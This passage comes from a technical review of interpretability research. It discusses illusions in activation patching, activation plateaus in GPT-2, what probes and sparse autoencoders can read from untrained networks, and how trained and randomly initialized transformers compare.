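Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching can mislead for a related reason. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units. The hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and the output weights are (0, 2, 1). Only unit 3 passes x to the output. Unit 1 also carries x, but its output weight is zero. Unit 2 could affect the output, but its activation is always zero, so they call it dormant.

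Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5. Patching unit 3 changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching unit 1 or unit 2 separately does nothing. But patching along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2 changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Along this direction, the two runs differ only because of unit 1, but the patch transfers part of that difference to unit 2, which affects the output. The output alone therefore doesn't distinguish this direction from unit 3.

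Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in GPT-2, a transformer. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running vector called the residual stream. Given a sentence about Mary and John that ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that some components in layers 7 and 8 signal which name is repeated, and that later components use this signal to copy the other name. It had found no significant role for the block of ordinary units in layer 8.

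They nevertheless found a direction in this block that seemed to matter, using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect on the output. Patching along the direction lowered the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds, by 46.7 percent on average, whereas patching the entire block raised it by 8 percent. The block has 3,072 units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on anything later. When they removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5 percent.

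A direction trained in the residual stream passed the same check. It lowered the preference by 140.7 percent, enough to make the model choose the wrong name in about three quarters of cases. It still lowered the preference by 127.5 percent after its ineffective part was removed.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the developers of distributed alignment search, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They say that these effects are facts about the network's geometry, not illusions. They apply the check to unit 3 of the toy network, the supposedly genuine direction. The part of (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20 percent of the effect remains and the check would reject the correct answer.

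That figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to a unit vector, as patching along a direction normally requires, the output is the full 5, but the misleading direction, treated the same way, also gives 5. This happens because the toy network's single output depends on the activations only through the direction (0, 2, 1), and removing the ineffective part of either direction leaves (0, 2, 1). The check therefore cannot separate the two directions in this network, as Wu and colleagues suspected for a different reason. Makelov and colleagues had noted that the distinction is artificial here, because a rotation of the hidden layer can give the misleading direction the role of unit 3. They argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

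The disagreement about GPT-2 is partly about measurement. Patching the suspicious direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2 percent of cases. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a consistent shift of about half the log-odds matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own. Both groups find a strong effect in the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues changed the answer in about 70 percent of cases.

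Neither side disputes that an intervention can move activations along a direction in which ordinary inputs do not move them. Such a direction is available, and later weights respond to it, but it carries no feature for the network to use. Untrained networks must have many similar directions, because random weights respond at least slightly to almost every direction.

### When a part does more than the whole

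In GPT-2, patching one direction in the block had a larger effect than patching the whole block. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that this is common and that most of the excess comes from how researchers train the direction. The paper proves that, for small changes, the effects of patching orthogonal parts of an activation vector add up to the effect of patching all of it. So one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect on the output.

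Makelov and colleagues' toy network is linear, so the effect of patching along a direction and the effect of patching everything orthogonal to it add up exactly to the effect of patching all three activations, however large the change. Replacing all three activations on input 1 with those from input 5 raises the output from 1 to 5. Patching only along roughly (0.44, 0.55, 0.71) raises it to about 9.3, while patching everything orthogonal to that direction would lower it by about 4.3. A training objective that always rewards a larger effect would favor this direction over unit 3, even though unit 3 alone reproduces the network's behavior.

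Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the effect of learned directions at the last activation vector before the output, where patching the whole vector has exactly the same effect as switching the input. A direction learned with the usual training objective had a larger effect than this on almost all tasks, and one three times as large when the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B completed movie reviews. The excess mostly disappeared when they changed only the objective, training the direction to match the network's own effect instead of producing the largest possible one. Deeper inside the networks, some learned directions had an effect even where patching the whole vector had no significant one. They recommend patching the whole vector as a reference for any learned direction.

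### How networks respond to random directions

Researchers can compare how a network responds to candidate features and to random directions, instead of training a direction to have an effect. Theories of computation in superposition predict that the responses will differ. To keep interference from building up over many layers, a network should suppress small disturbances spread over many features, such as those a random direction causes, while still responding to a change in a single feature.

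Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found signs of this suppression. When they rotated an activation vector from real text toward a random direction, the model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. Artificial vectors drawn at random had no such plateau around them. The predictions also changed sooner when they moved the vector toward another real activation than toward a random one.

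In a later note on the report, Heimersheim expressed less confidence in the finding about sensitive directions, because *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) had found that the choice of random directions might explain most of the difference. A commenter on the original report also argued that neither result requires superposition, since a model that works well and represents features linearly should behave this way.

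Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not fully capture whatever produces the plateaus. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activation vectors from an SAE's latents and found no plateaus around them like those around real activations.

The plateaus are a product of training. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 pairs of unrelated text fragments and gradually changed the activation vector just after the first layer from one fragment's to the other's. In trained models, the output typically stayed almost constant, changed abruptly somewhere in the middle and then stayed almost constant again. In randomly initialized models, it changed at a nearly steady rate. The jump became sharper as training progressed and was sharper in larger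 models. The models were mostly from two families. Several others gave similar results, but Gemma was an exception.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, returned to individual directions with a more careful test. They disturbed an early layer along one direction, along another and along mixtures of the two, and recorded how large the disturbance had to be before a late layer changed by a set amount. They then fitted the curve

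(a/a₁)ᵖ + (b/a₂)ᵖ = 1

Here a and b are the sizes of the disturbance along the two directions when the change in the late layer reaches the set amount, and a₁ and a₂ are the sizes needed along each direction alone. If p is 2, an even mixture must be as large as either pure direction, after adjusting for how sensitive the model is to each. If p is larger, the mixture must be larger, so the pure directions have a special status: the model is more sensitive to them than to the mixture. A response with p = 2 can give special status to at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions, and superposition needs more than that.

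The researchers tested contrastive directions, which are differences between average activations for matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for these directions, 2.19 for the most active SAE latents and 2.16 for directions optimized to have a large effect. Random directions and two stricter controls had medians between 1.97 and 2.02. One control used differences between randomly paired activations, which share the statistics of contrastive directions but not their meaning. The result for contrastive directions held in five other models, and p fell steadily toward 2 as the researchers rotated contrastive directions toward random ones.

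The difference is consistent but small. With p = 2.3, an even mixture has to be only about 5 percent larger than a pure direction. The true difference may be larger, because contrastive directions probably only approximate the model's own features. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, but between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 with them.

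A high p is not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with a high p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. The plateaus might also reflect general robustness to unusual activations rather than a mechanism that corrects errors in particular features.

All six models were trained. If a network responds linearly, the squared change in a later layer grows with the square of the disturbance, so p = 2. Janiak and colleagues found nearly steady curves in untrained models, so their result suggests that no direction would be special there, but measuring p directly at initialization would be a better test.

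## What can already be read out of an untrained network?

An untrained network carries some features in a trivial sense. If a random layer turns two words into different activation vectors, a readout can tell the words apart. A random layer also makes new combinations of its inputs readable, and it can do so for far more combinations than it has units. This makes a much stronger case that features precede training.

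### All pairwise ANDs from one random layer

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer whose inputs are each 0 or 1, with only a few equal to 1 at a time. A thousand inputs form 499,500 pairs, so using a separate unit to compute the AND of each pair would take 499,500 units. The paper proves that with a much smaller random layer, every one of these ANDs can almost certainly be read, to within a small error, as a weighted sum of the layer's activations.

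The idea is easiest to see in a partly designed layer whose units have weights of 1 and a bias of −1, as in Adler and Shavit's construction. Each unit is connected to a small random subset of the inputs, chosen without regard to which ANDs will be read out. The readout for the AND of inputs 1 and 2 averages the units connected to both. A third active input disturbs only the units in this group that are also connected to it, and their share shrinks as the layer grows, so averaging reduces the interference.

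In an ordinary random layer, every unit is connected to every input, with both positive and negative weights. Hänni and colleagues cover this case too, with normally distributed weights and no biases. For any two inputs, the units fall into four groups of about equal size, according to the signs of their two weights. If the weights have a standard deviation of 1 and no other input is active, the average activations are as follows.

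| Signs of the two weights | Only input 1 | Only input 2 | Both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| − − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| + − | 0.80 | 0 | 0.33 |
| − + | 0 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The readout adds the two groups with matching signs and subtracts the other two. With only one input present, it gives 0.80 − 0.80 = 0. With both, it gives about 0.9, and dividing by that number gives 1. Without the ReLU, the group with two negative weights would average −1.60 and cancel the signal.

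The actual group averages vary by chance, so the readout makes small errors. The signal adds up across units while the random errors partly cancel, so when two inputs are active, the typical error for a layer with d units is about 4.3/√d, or about 0.04 for 10,000 units. A normal approximation suggests that 40,000 units are enough to read all 499,500 ANDs to within 0.2, whichever two inputs are active. About 60,000 units would do the same for a million inputs, which form 500 billion pairs.

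This efficiency depends on sparsity. By the same calculation, increasing the number of active inputs from two to ten requires about 40 times as many units for the same typical error. The correct scale for the readout also changes with the number of active inputs, so the detailed version of the theorem either assumes that all input vectors have about the same length or adds layers to equalize their lengths. The theorem does allow the inputs to be in superposition already.

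Every AND of two inputs is linearly readable even without the random layer, in the weak sense that a threshold on a weighted sum separates the cases. For inputs b₁ and b₂, the weighted sum (b₁ + b₂)/2 − 1/4 is always within 1/4 of their AND, so a threshold at 1/2 classifies every case correctly. No weighted sum of the raw inputs can guarantee a smaller error, but a wide enough random layer can make the error arbitrarily small.

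Someone who knows the random network's weights has to construct these readouts, one for each pair, since nothing in the network performs them. Hänni and colleagues conclude that probes, and perhaps sparse autoencoders, can find features that the network never uses.

### Exclusive ORs

The exclusive OR (XOR) of two features is true when exactly one of them is present. No threshold on a weighted sum of the two raw features can compute XOR, so it is a better test of what a layer adds. If b₁ and b₂ are 1 when their features are present and 0 otherwise, XOR equals b₁ + b₂ − 2(b₁ AND b₂). A layer that makes both inputs and their AND readable as numbers therefore makes their XOR readable too.

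Rohin Shah suggested that a language model which linearly represents two features will also linearly represent their XOR, even with no obvious use for it. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, thought this absurd and ran experiments to refute it, but conceded after seeing the results that Shah was right. The inputs were statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", half of them preceded by "Alice:" and half by "Bob:". Linear probes on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B classified almost perfectly whether a statement either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both.

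Hänni and colleagues suggest that their theorem could explain this result. However, Marks had already tested a similar explanation by shuffling the weights within each part of the model, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the overall distribution of its weights. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not" separately, but their accuracy on the XOR was no better than 75 percent. A probe can reach that score by computing OR, which differs from XOR in only one of the four cases. The trained weights therefore contributed something to the result that random weights did not.

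Replies to the post support the same conclusion. One commenter found that probes on the small model Pythia-70m exceeded 75 percent accuracy only at the last layer, and only at training step 16,000. Another fed vectors of ones and minus ones through ten random ReLU layers. The XOR of two entries was not readable when each entry appeared once, but it was when the input contained many copies of each.

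These results are compatible with the theorem. When every entry of a long vector is nonzero, any two entries contribute only a small part of a unit's input, and the signal from their combination is lost among the rest. Copying those two entries increases their share. Similarly, "Alice" and "not" may be minor influences on the final activation vector in a shuffled language model. The theorem also guarantees only that a good readout exists, not that a probe will find it from a limited number of examples.

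There is also a limit on how many XORs any network, trained or not, can make linearly readable. With N features there are 2^N possible XORs, counting those that combine three or more features. A commenter used a theorem by Forster to show that if every combination of features can occur, reading all the XORs linearly takes at least about 2^(N/2) dimensions. The 5,120 dimensions of LLaMA-2-13B would therefore be enough for at most 24 features.

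### What random features cannot cheaply express

If we freeze a random layer and train only the weights that add up its outputs, we get a random-feature model. Its output is

u₁f₁(x) + u₂f₂(x) + … + uᵣfᵣ(x)

where the r functions fᵢ are fixed before anyone chooses the task and only the weights uᵢ are adjustable. Anything that a weighted sum can read from an untrained layer has this form, so the limits of random-feature models are also limits on what an untrained layer carries linearly.

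Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, prove both positive and negative results about what random features can learn. Random features can learn polynomials of low degree, and for a fixed degree, the number of units needed grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. This covers the AND of two inputs, which is their product, a polynomial of degree 2. The guarantee is extremely loose, and for ten inputs and degree 2 the formula gives more than 10¹⁰⁰ units. Yehudai and Shamir also cite a later result by Ghorbani and colleagues that random features fit polynomials of high degree poorly in high dimensions.

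Even a simple linear target can require many random directions to approximate well. Suppose we want to estimate the input's component along one particular direction in d dimensions from a weighted sum of its components along random directions. With at most d/2 random directions, the average squared error is almost certainly at least a quarter of the target's variance, however well we choose the weights. This is because the random directions span a subspace chosen independently of the target, and much of the target lies outside it.

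For a nonlinear target the cost can become exponential. The target in their main theorem is a single ReLU unit with a weight vector of length d³ and a suitable bias, and the inputs are normally distributed. To approximate it with an average squared error of at most 1/50, a random-feature model must satisfy

r · max|uᵢ| ≥ exp(cd) / (200d⁴)

for some constant c > 0. So either the number of features or the size of the largest readout weight has to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The random features may themselves be the outputs of a deep network, provided that its first layer is random.

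The proof adds up about 6d² ReLU units that share a weight vector but have different biases, which produces a wave that rises and falls many times along that vector's direction. If the direction is random, the wave's average squared correlation with any function fixed in advance falls exponentially with d. A weighted sum of random features therefore cannot match the wave unless it has exponentially many terms or exponentially large weights. If random features could approximate every one of the ReLU units without meeting either condition, adding up those approximations would approximate the wave without meeting either condition too. So at least one of the units must also require exponentially many terms or exponentially large weights. Because the random weights favor no direction, the same holds for every direction of the target.

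The theorem sets a demanding standard because a unit with such large weights has very large outputs, and an error of 1/50 is tiny in comparison. Yehudai and Shamir show that the exponential bound can also apply to smaller weights if the permitted error is smaller. For a weight vector of length 1, it applies only if the permitted error is below roughly 1/(50d³). A random layer of reasonable size might still roughly approximate an ordinary unit.

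In a layer with r units, a reading along any direction is a weighted sum of the same r functions. The layer therefore has at most r linearly independent readings, even though its activation space has exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions. The 499,500 ANDs fit into 40,000 units only because the readings are allowed to be slightly wrong and few inputs are active at once.

High dimension can even make matters worse, because random directions are almost always far from any one chosen in advance. A random unit is therefore very unlikely to have weights close to those a task requires.

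Gradient descent can avoid needing such width by changing the weights inside the unit. Yehudai and Shamir note that standard methods easily learn a single ReLU unit from normally distributed inputs, although the existing proofs mostly leave out the bias. So some functions that a network can learn quickly cannot be read out linearly at initialization at any practical width. This is strong evidence that training can do more than select from what a random layer already carries.

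### Selective units and trainable embeddings

Two experiments from 2021 looked at single units instead of readouts. In *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, Kim, Jang and colleagues showed images of dots to a randomly initialized copy of AlexNet, an image classifier, and found units that responded most strongly to a particular number of dots. The researchers traced this preference to earlier units whose activity rose or fell steadily with the number. A randomly weighted sum of these two kinds of units can peak at a number in between. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues found units in randomly initialized networks that responded more strongly to faces than to other objects, and used those units' responses to detect faces.

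These units carry information about numbers and faces, but they are easy to overinterpret. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet has 43,264 units, so a statistical test with a 1 percent false-positive rate would pick out more than 400 of them even if none had a real preference. A unit should therefore count as selective only if its preference persists on new images. Baek and colleagues also found untrained units that preferred various objects other than faces, which suggests that untrained networks contain units with a wide range of preferences rather than a special readiness for faces.

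Some of what an untrained convolutional network appears to get from its random weights comes from its architecture. Its designers connected each unit to a small patch of the image and applied the same weights at every position, and these choices already suit images. The choice of components also affects what untrained networks tend to compute. For example, random networks with ReLUs favor simple functions, but other components can remove this tendency.

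Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trained only the embedding layers of randomly initialized transformers. These layers encode the input tokens as vectors and convert the final vectors back into predictions. All other weights stayed random. The resulting models could do modular arithmetic, add decimal numbers, balance parentheses and recall associations given in the prompt. They could also produce text with some properties of natural language. Zhong and Andreas concluded that some algorithmic abilities are present before training and become accessible with suitably structured inputs.

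A probe can only read the activations a network already produces, whereas training the embeddings can find an encoding of the inputs that makes the random layers do something useful. The experiment therefore shows that the random layers can carry out the computation for *some* encoding of the numbers, but not that an untrained transformer, with its random embeddings, already represents the sum of two numbers anywhere.

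### How much of the feature is in the reader?

A probe is itself trained, so a successful probe may have learned the feature instead of finding it in the network. The risk is greatest when there are few training examples. Marks trained probes on 2,400 statements in a space of 5,120 dimensions. With so few statements, a linear probe can normally fit any labels, even random ones, so only its accuracy on new statements is informative.

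Testing a probe on new examples does not always rule out memorization, because they may share words with the old ones. An untrained network gives every occurrence of "table" a similar activation vector, so a flexible probe trained to identify parts of speech can memorize that this vector means "noun" and be right about "table" in new sentences. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this by assigning each word an arbitrary label, such as 7 for "table" and 3 for "run", and training the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The network cannot have learned an arbitrary assignment, so success on this control task measures how well the probe can memorize. A probe is selective if it does much better on the real task than on the control.

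Some researchers hoped to avoid the problem by intervening on the network. They propose an algorithm that the network might implement, look for a part of the activations that corresponds to one of the algorithm's variables, and swap that part between two inputs. If the output changes as it would in the algorithm, they count the variable as found. They locate the part by training an alignment map, an invertible function that converts the activation vector into new coordinates. Distributed alignment search, the method behind the dispute about GPT-2, uses a rotation as its alignment map.

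*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method proves nothing if the map can be any invertible function. For any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some map aligns the two. This holds under fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different activations and that every output is reachable from some activation vector. Roughly, the map can contain the algorithm itself. It can identify the inputs from their activations, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and supply an activation vector that leads to that output.

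The theorem only covers networks that solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that don't. In one task, as in the GPT-2 experiments, the model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. The proposed algorithm had a single inner variable, the order in which the two names recur. Using nonlinear maps, Sutter and colleagues reached 100 percent accuracy on the swaps in randomly initialized Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models cannot do the task even after training. On a separate task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, the most complex map reached over 80 percent accuracy on a small, randomly initialized network.

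The result depended on whether the map was linear. In the largest Pythia model, which starts to learn the task at about step 3,000, an eight-layer nonlinear map was almost perfect at every stage, even before training began. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose along with the model's. The nonlinear maps failed on test sentences with names they had not been trained on, so they had partly memorized the names. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify the tempting conclusion that linear maps show what the network really encodes. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network, so they too may have learned part of the task.

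*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, makes the worry about linear maps concrete with an imagined language model. The model has an extra unit that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female but has no outgoing weights. Suppose that this unit is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and that another direction controls the verb, giving "is" when negative and "are" when positive. Both words are singular and have −1 in the verb direction, so their activations are (−2, −1) and (2, −1). Patching the direction halfway between the two axes from "woman" into "man" changes (−2, −1) to (0, 1), so the model continues with "are". The patch seems to show that gender controls the number of the verb, although the model makes no such connection.

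A parasite feature joins a direction that distinguishes inputs to a direction that steers the output, even though the two concern different concepts. The model normally uses the steering direction, unlike the dormant directions discussed by Makelov and colleagues. Experiments on real models, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations, found parasite features in a grammatical task and in two-digit addition. High accuracy under a linear intervention is therefore not enough to show that a network uses a feature.

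### What success shows for each kind of reader

The more freedom a reader has, the less its success shows about the network. One way to measure what a random layer contributes is to give the same reader the raw inputs and compare. A linear reader can already classify ANDs from the raw inputs, so doing so after a random layer shows little. Classifying XORs after the layer shows that the layer contributed something, because a linear reader can't do that from the raw inputs alone.

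| Reader | What it can adjust | What success at initialization shows |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, tested on new examples | One weight per unit and a constant | The layer carries the feature in a form that a single later unit could read |
| Weighted sum that fails on the raw inputs | The same | The random layer also computed part of the feature |
| Trained embeddings and output layer | How inputs enter and how outputs are read | The random interior can perform the computation for some encoding |
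| Flexible nonlinear probe | Many weights in several layers | The activations preserve enough information to compute the feature |
| Unrestricted alignment map | Everything, as long as it is invertible | Little more than that different inputs remain distinguishable |

In the table, only the weighted sums give much support to the view that features exist before training. A wide random layer carries an enormous number of simple combinations of sparse inputs, in a form that the next layer could use by changing only its own weights. But before training, those weights are random too, so the next layer responds to all the combinations at once without favoring the ones that matter for a task. The network therefore does not yet use the features it carries at initialization.

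## What do sparse autoencoders find in untrained transformers?

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find features that researchers haven't chosen in advance, so they can train one on an untrained network and see whether it finds anything meaningful. If it does, they still have to work out whether what it found came from the network, the text or the method.

### Five versions of the same model

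Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on five versions of the Pythia language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- The trained model.
- The step-0 model, which has the published weights from before the first training step.
- A re-randomized model, in which random numbers replace all the weights but keep the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix.
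- A re-randomized model that keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens.
- A control that keeps the trained weights but receives fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding. The word "cat" then has a different vector every time it occurs.

Only the step-0 model is a true initialization. Both re-randomized models keep the overall scale of the trained weights. The one with trained embeddings also keeps whatever those embeddings learned about which words are similar, so a feature found in that model could come from training.

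The SAEs took the residual stream as input and had 64 latents per dimension of that input, or about 262,000 in the largest model. For each token, an SAE kept its 32 most active latents and set the rest to zero.

There are too many latents to interpret by hand, so Heap and colleagues automated the test with a language model, Llama 3.1 70B. The model reads passages in which a latent is strongly active and writes a short explanation, such as "the word vegetables". They then give it passages with certain tokens marked, and it uses the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens activate the latent. In "use any vegetables you like", marking "vegetables" would be correct and marking "any" would be incorrect. EleutherAI calls this method fuzzing. The score is the chance that the model rates a correct marking above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1.

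In the largest model, the scores of the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest model, and the gap narrowed as model size increased. The SAEs reconstructed the activations of trained and random models about equally well. On reconstruction, the re-randomized models were closer to the trained model than the step-0 model was, perhaps because they kept the trained model's scale.

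Heap and colleagues report individual results for two latents from each of eight layers of the largest model. The table averages these results for four of the versions. "Token spread" is the entropy of a latent's activation across tokens. It is 0 if all the activation falls on a single token and rises as the activation spreads over more of them.

| Version | Score, layers 0–12 | Score, layers 16–28 | Token spread, layers 0–12 | Token spread, layers 16–28 |
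|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomized | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomized, trained embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Each average covers only eight latents, so small differences mean little. Over all sixteen latents, the trained model averages 0.85 and both re-randomized models average 0.87. Two latents from the first layer of the step-0 model had similar scores of 0.82 and 0.84.

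The control has the trained weights but no consistent token embeddings, and it scores no better than chance. A random network with consistent embeddings scores about as well as the trained model. So the test depends heavily on whether each token has a stable vector, and very little on whether the rest of the network has learned anything.

### Latents for single tokens

Unlike the score, the token spread distinguishes the trained model from the random ones. It rises from layer to layer in the trained model but stays low in every layer of the random models. Heap and colleagues found the same pattern in their full samples of 100 latents per SAE.

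Some latents in untrained transformers track a string of letters regardless of its meaning. One latent in layer 12 of the step-0 model responds to the word "trainers", which in its strongest examples refers to tennis coaches at a club, training devices and a pair of running shoes. A latent in layer 20 of the fully re-randomized model responds to "Stark" in the town of Starkville, the company Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark. Another, in layer 12, responds to the fragment "uter" in both "commuter" and "Duterte".

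By contrast, one latent in layer 20 of the trained model responds to parts of different surnames in passages about Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman. It has a token spread of 0.64 and still scores 0.90. Among the 32 latents printed for the re-randomized models, the two highest spreads are 0.35 and 0.37, and those latents score only 0.62 and 0.66. In the full samples, latents from random models were generally harder to explain the more tokens they responded to. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many tokens and were still easy to explain.

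This also explains why the scores looked so similar. A latent that responds to one word is easy to describe, so a model full of such latents scores well. In the table, the later layers of the trained model score lower than those of the random models, probably because the trained model's latents are harder to describe.

The automatic explanations add errors. The printed examples for one latent in layer 28 of the trained model all mention the company Procter & Gamble, but its explanation, which scored 0.71, describes short fragments of words. A latent from the fully re-randomized model scored 0.95 with the explanation "polite expressions of gratitude", although each of its printed examples contains the letters "cou", as in "couple". In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues tested several such scores on two language models and found that the scores depend on how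 the testing is done as well as on the latents. The score also seems to depend little on how good the SAE is. On the billion-parameter Pythia model, Heap and colleagues tried a tiny SAE with two latents per dimension and only four active at once. It rebuilt the activations much worse, but its latents scored about the same.

Sparse autoencoders can find features in an untrained transformer, but these are mostly token identities. Abstract features, such as being the surname of an actress, appear only after training.

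Random models may also carry features that an SAE misses. Hänni and colleagues proved that a random layer can make hundreds of thousands of ANDs readable, but each one accounts for a very small part of the activation vector. An SAE limited to 32 latents per token gains little by using one for such a small signal. The SAE results therefore show which features dominate an untrained transformer's activations, and a probe could still find fainter ones.

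### Where the sparse structure comes from

An SAE works well only if it can reconstruct each activation from a few latents. Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why this would work in a random network. The input may already have a sparse structure that the random weights preserve, or the weights may introduce sparse structure themselves.

The argument for preservation takes one line of algebra. Suppose that the input vector is x = Dz plus a little noise, where z lists the strengths of many features, most of them zero, and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a weight matrix W gives

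x′ = Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The list z is unchanged, so the same few features are active. Only their directions change, from the columns of D to the columns of WD.

For instance, if three features lie in a plane at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and W doubles the horizontal coordinate, the second feature's direction changes from (−0.5, 0.87) to (−1, 0.87). Inputs with only this feature still lie along a single ray, so an SAE can give it a latent. The argument works only if W keeps the directions distinct. If W erased the vertical coordinate, the second and third features would land on the same ray and no readout could distinguish them.

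Token embeddings are an extreme case of this structure. Here z has one entry for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and at any position exactly one entry is 1 and the rest are 0. The input is therefore about as sparse as it can be, even if the embeddings are random. This fits the single-token latents well, since an SAE with 262,000 latents has enough to give every token its own.

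The algebra leaves out the nonlinear steps in a real network. To test their effect, Heap and colleagues compressed three sparse features into two dimensions and passed the result through a small random network with one hidden layer of ReLUs. In a plot of the inputs, the points formed arms, one for each feature. The arms remained in the outputs, with fewer points between them, so the random network seemed to have sharpened the structure.

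A larger test used 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. Heap and colleagues compared this data with normally distributed noise that had the same mean and standard deviation but no sparse features. SAEs needed far less activation to rebuild the sparse data than to rebuild the noise. After both had passed through a random network, most of that difference disappeared, and both outputs were fairly easy to rebuild sparsely. Word vectors from GloVe, an older method for representing words, also became easier to rebuild sparsely after passing through a random network, and so did the matching noise.

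Both explanations therefore have some support, and Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more in transformers. The two explanations have different implications for whether features exist before training. Structure that the untrained network preserves from its input consists of real features, supplied by the text and the embeddings. Structure that appears when the input is noise cannot correspond to sparse features of the input, because the noise has none. A good sparse reconstruction is possible in either case, so it is poor evidence by itself that a network has features in superposition.

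### One-layer models and board games

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared a trained one-layer language model with a randomized version, which they made by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix. When they trained an SAE on the randomized model, many latents responded to single tokens, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for them. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would produce.

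The findings of Bricken and colleagues partly agree with those of Heap and colleagues, since in both cases the latents of random models that people could interpret were mostly tied to single tokens. Bricken and colleagues drew their conclusion from inspecting latents, which makes it obvious how narrow single-token latents are, whereas that narrowness raises an average fuzzing score. Bricken and colleagues also used a very small model, and Heap and colleagues found the widest gap between trained and random models in the smallest model they tested.

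Bricken and colleagues also tested how latents affect the model's output. An SAE is trained without information about what later weights do with the activations, so if changing a latent has a sensible effect on the output, that effect must come from the model and not from the data alone. One of their latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens that activate the latent. Removing this latent from Arabic passages made the model worse at predicting the Arabic text that followed. More generally, when they held a latent at a high value, the model generated text that matched the latent's interpretation. The trained model therefore uses these features. The random Pythia models offer no such evidence because they predict text very badly with or without an SAE.

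The difference between trained and random networks was much clearer in board games. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen et al., 2024) found that SAEs recovered considerably more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from one with random weights. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its sparse structure corresponds to meaning. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare, and so is the concept it expresses, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork (one knight attacking two pieces) need not be rare.

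The tests also measure different things. The chess model reads a game as a list of moves, and no single move shows where all the pieces are. A network has to work that out from the moves so far, so preserving the input isn't enough. A feature can pass the fuzzing test by matching any property that someone can describe, including one that is already obvious from the input. Chess is the harder test of whether an untrained network has a *particular* feature, and the random network did badly on it.

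### Autoencoders with random parts

Other work randomizes the SAE instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two fully trained language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The random directions in their results are the autoencoder's initial directions, so the results are not direct evidence about what a network contains before training.

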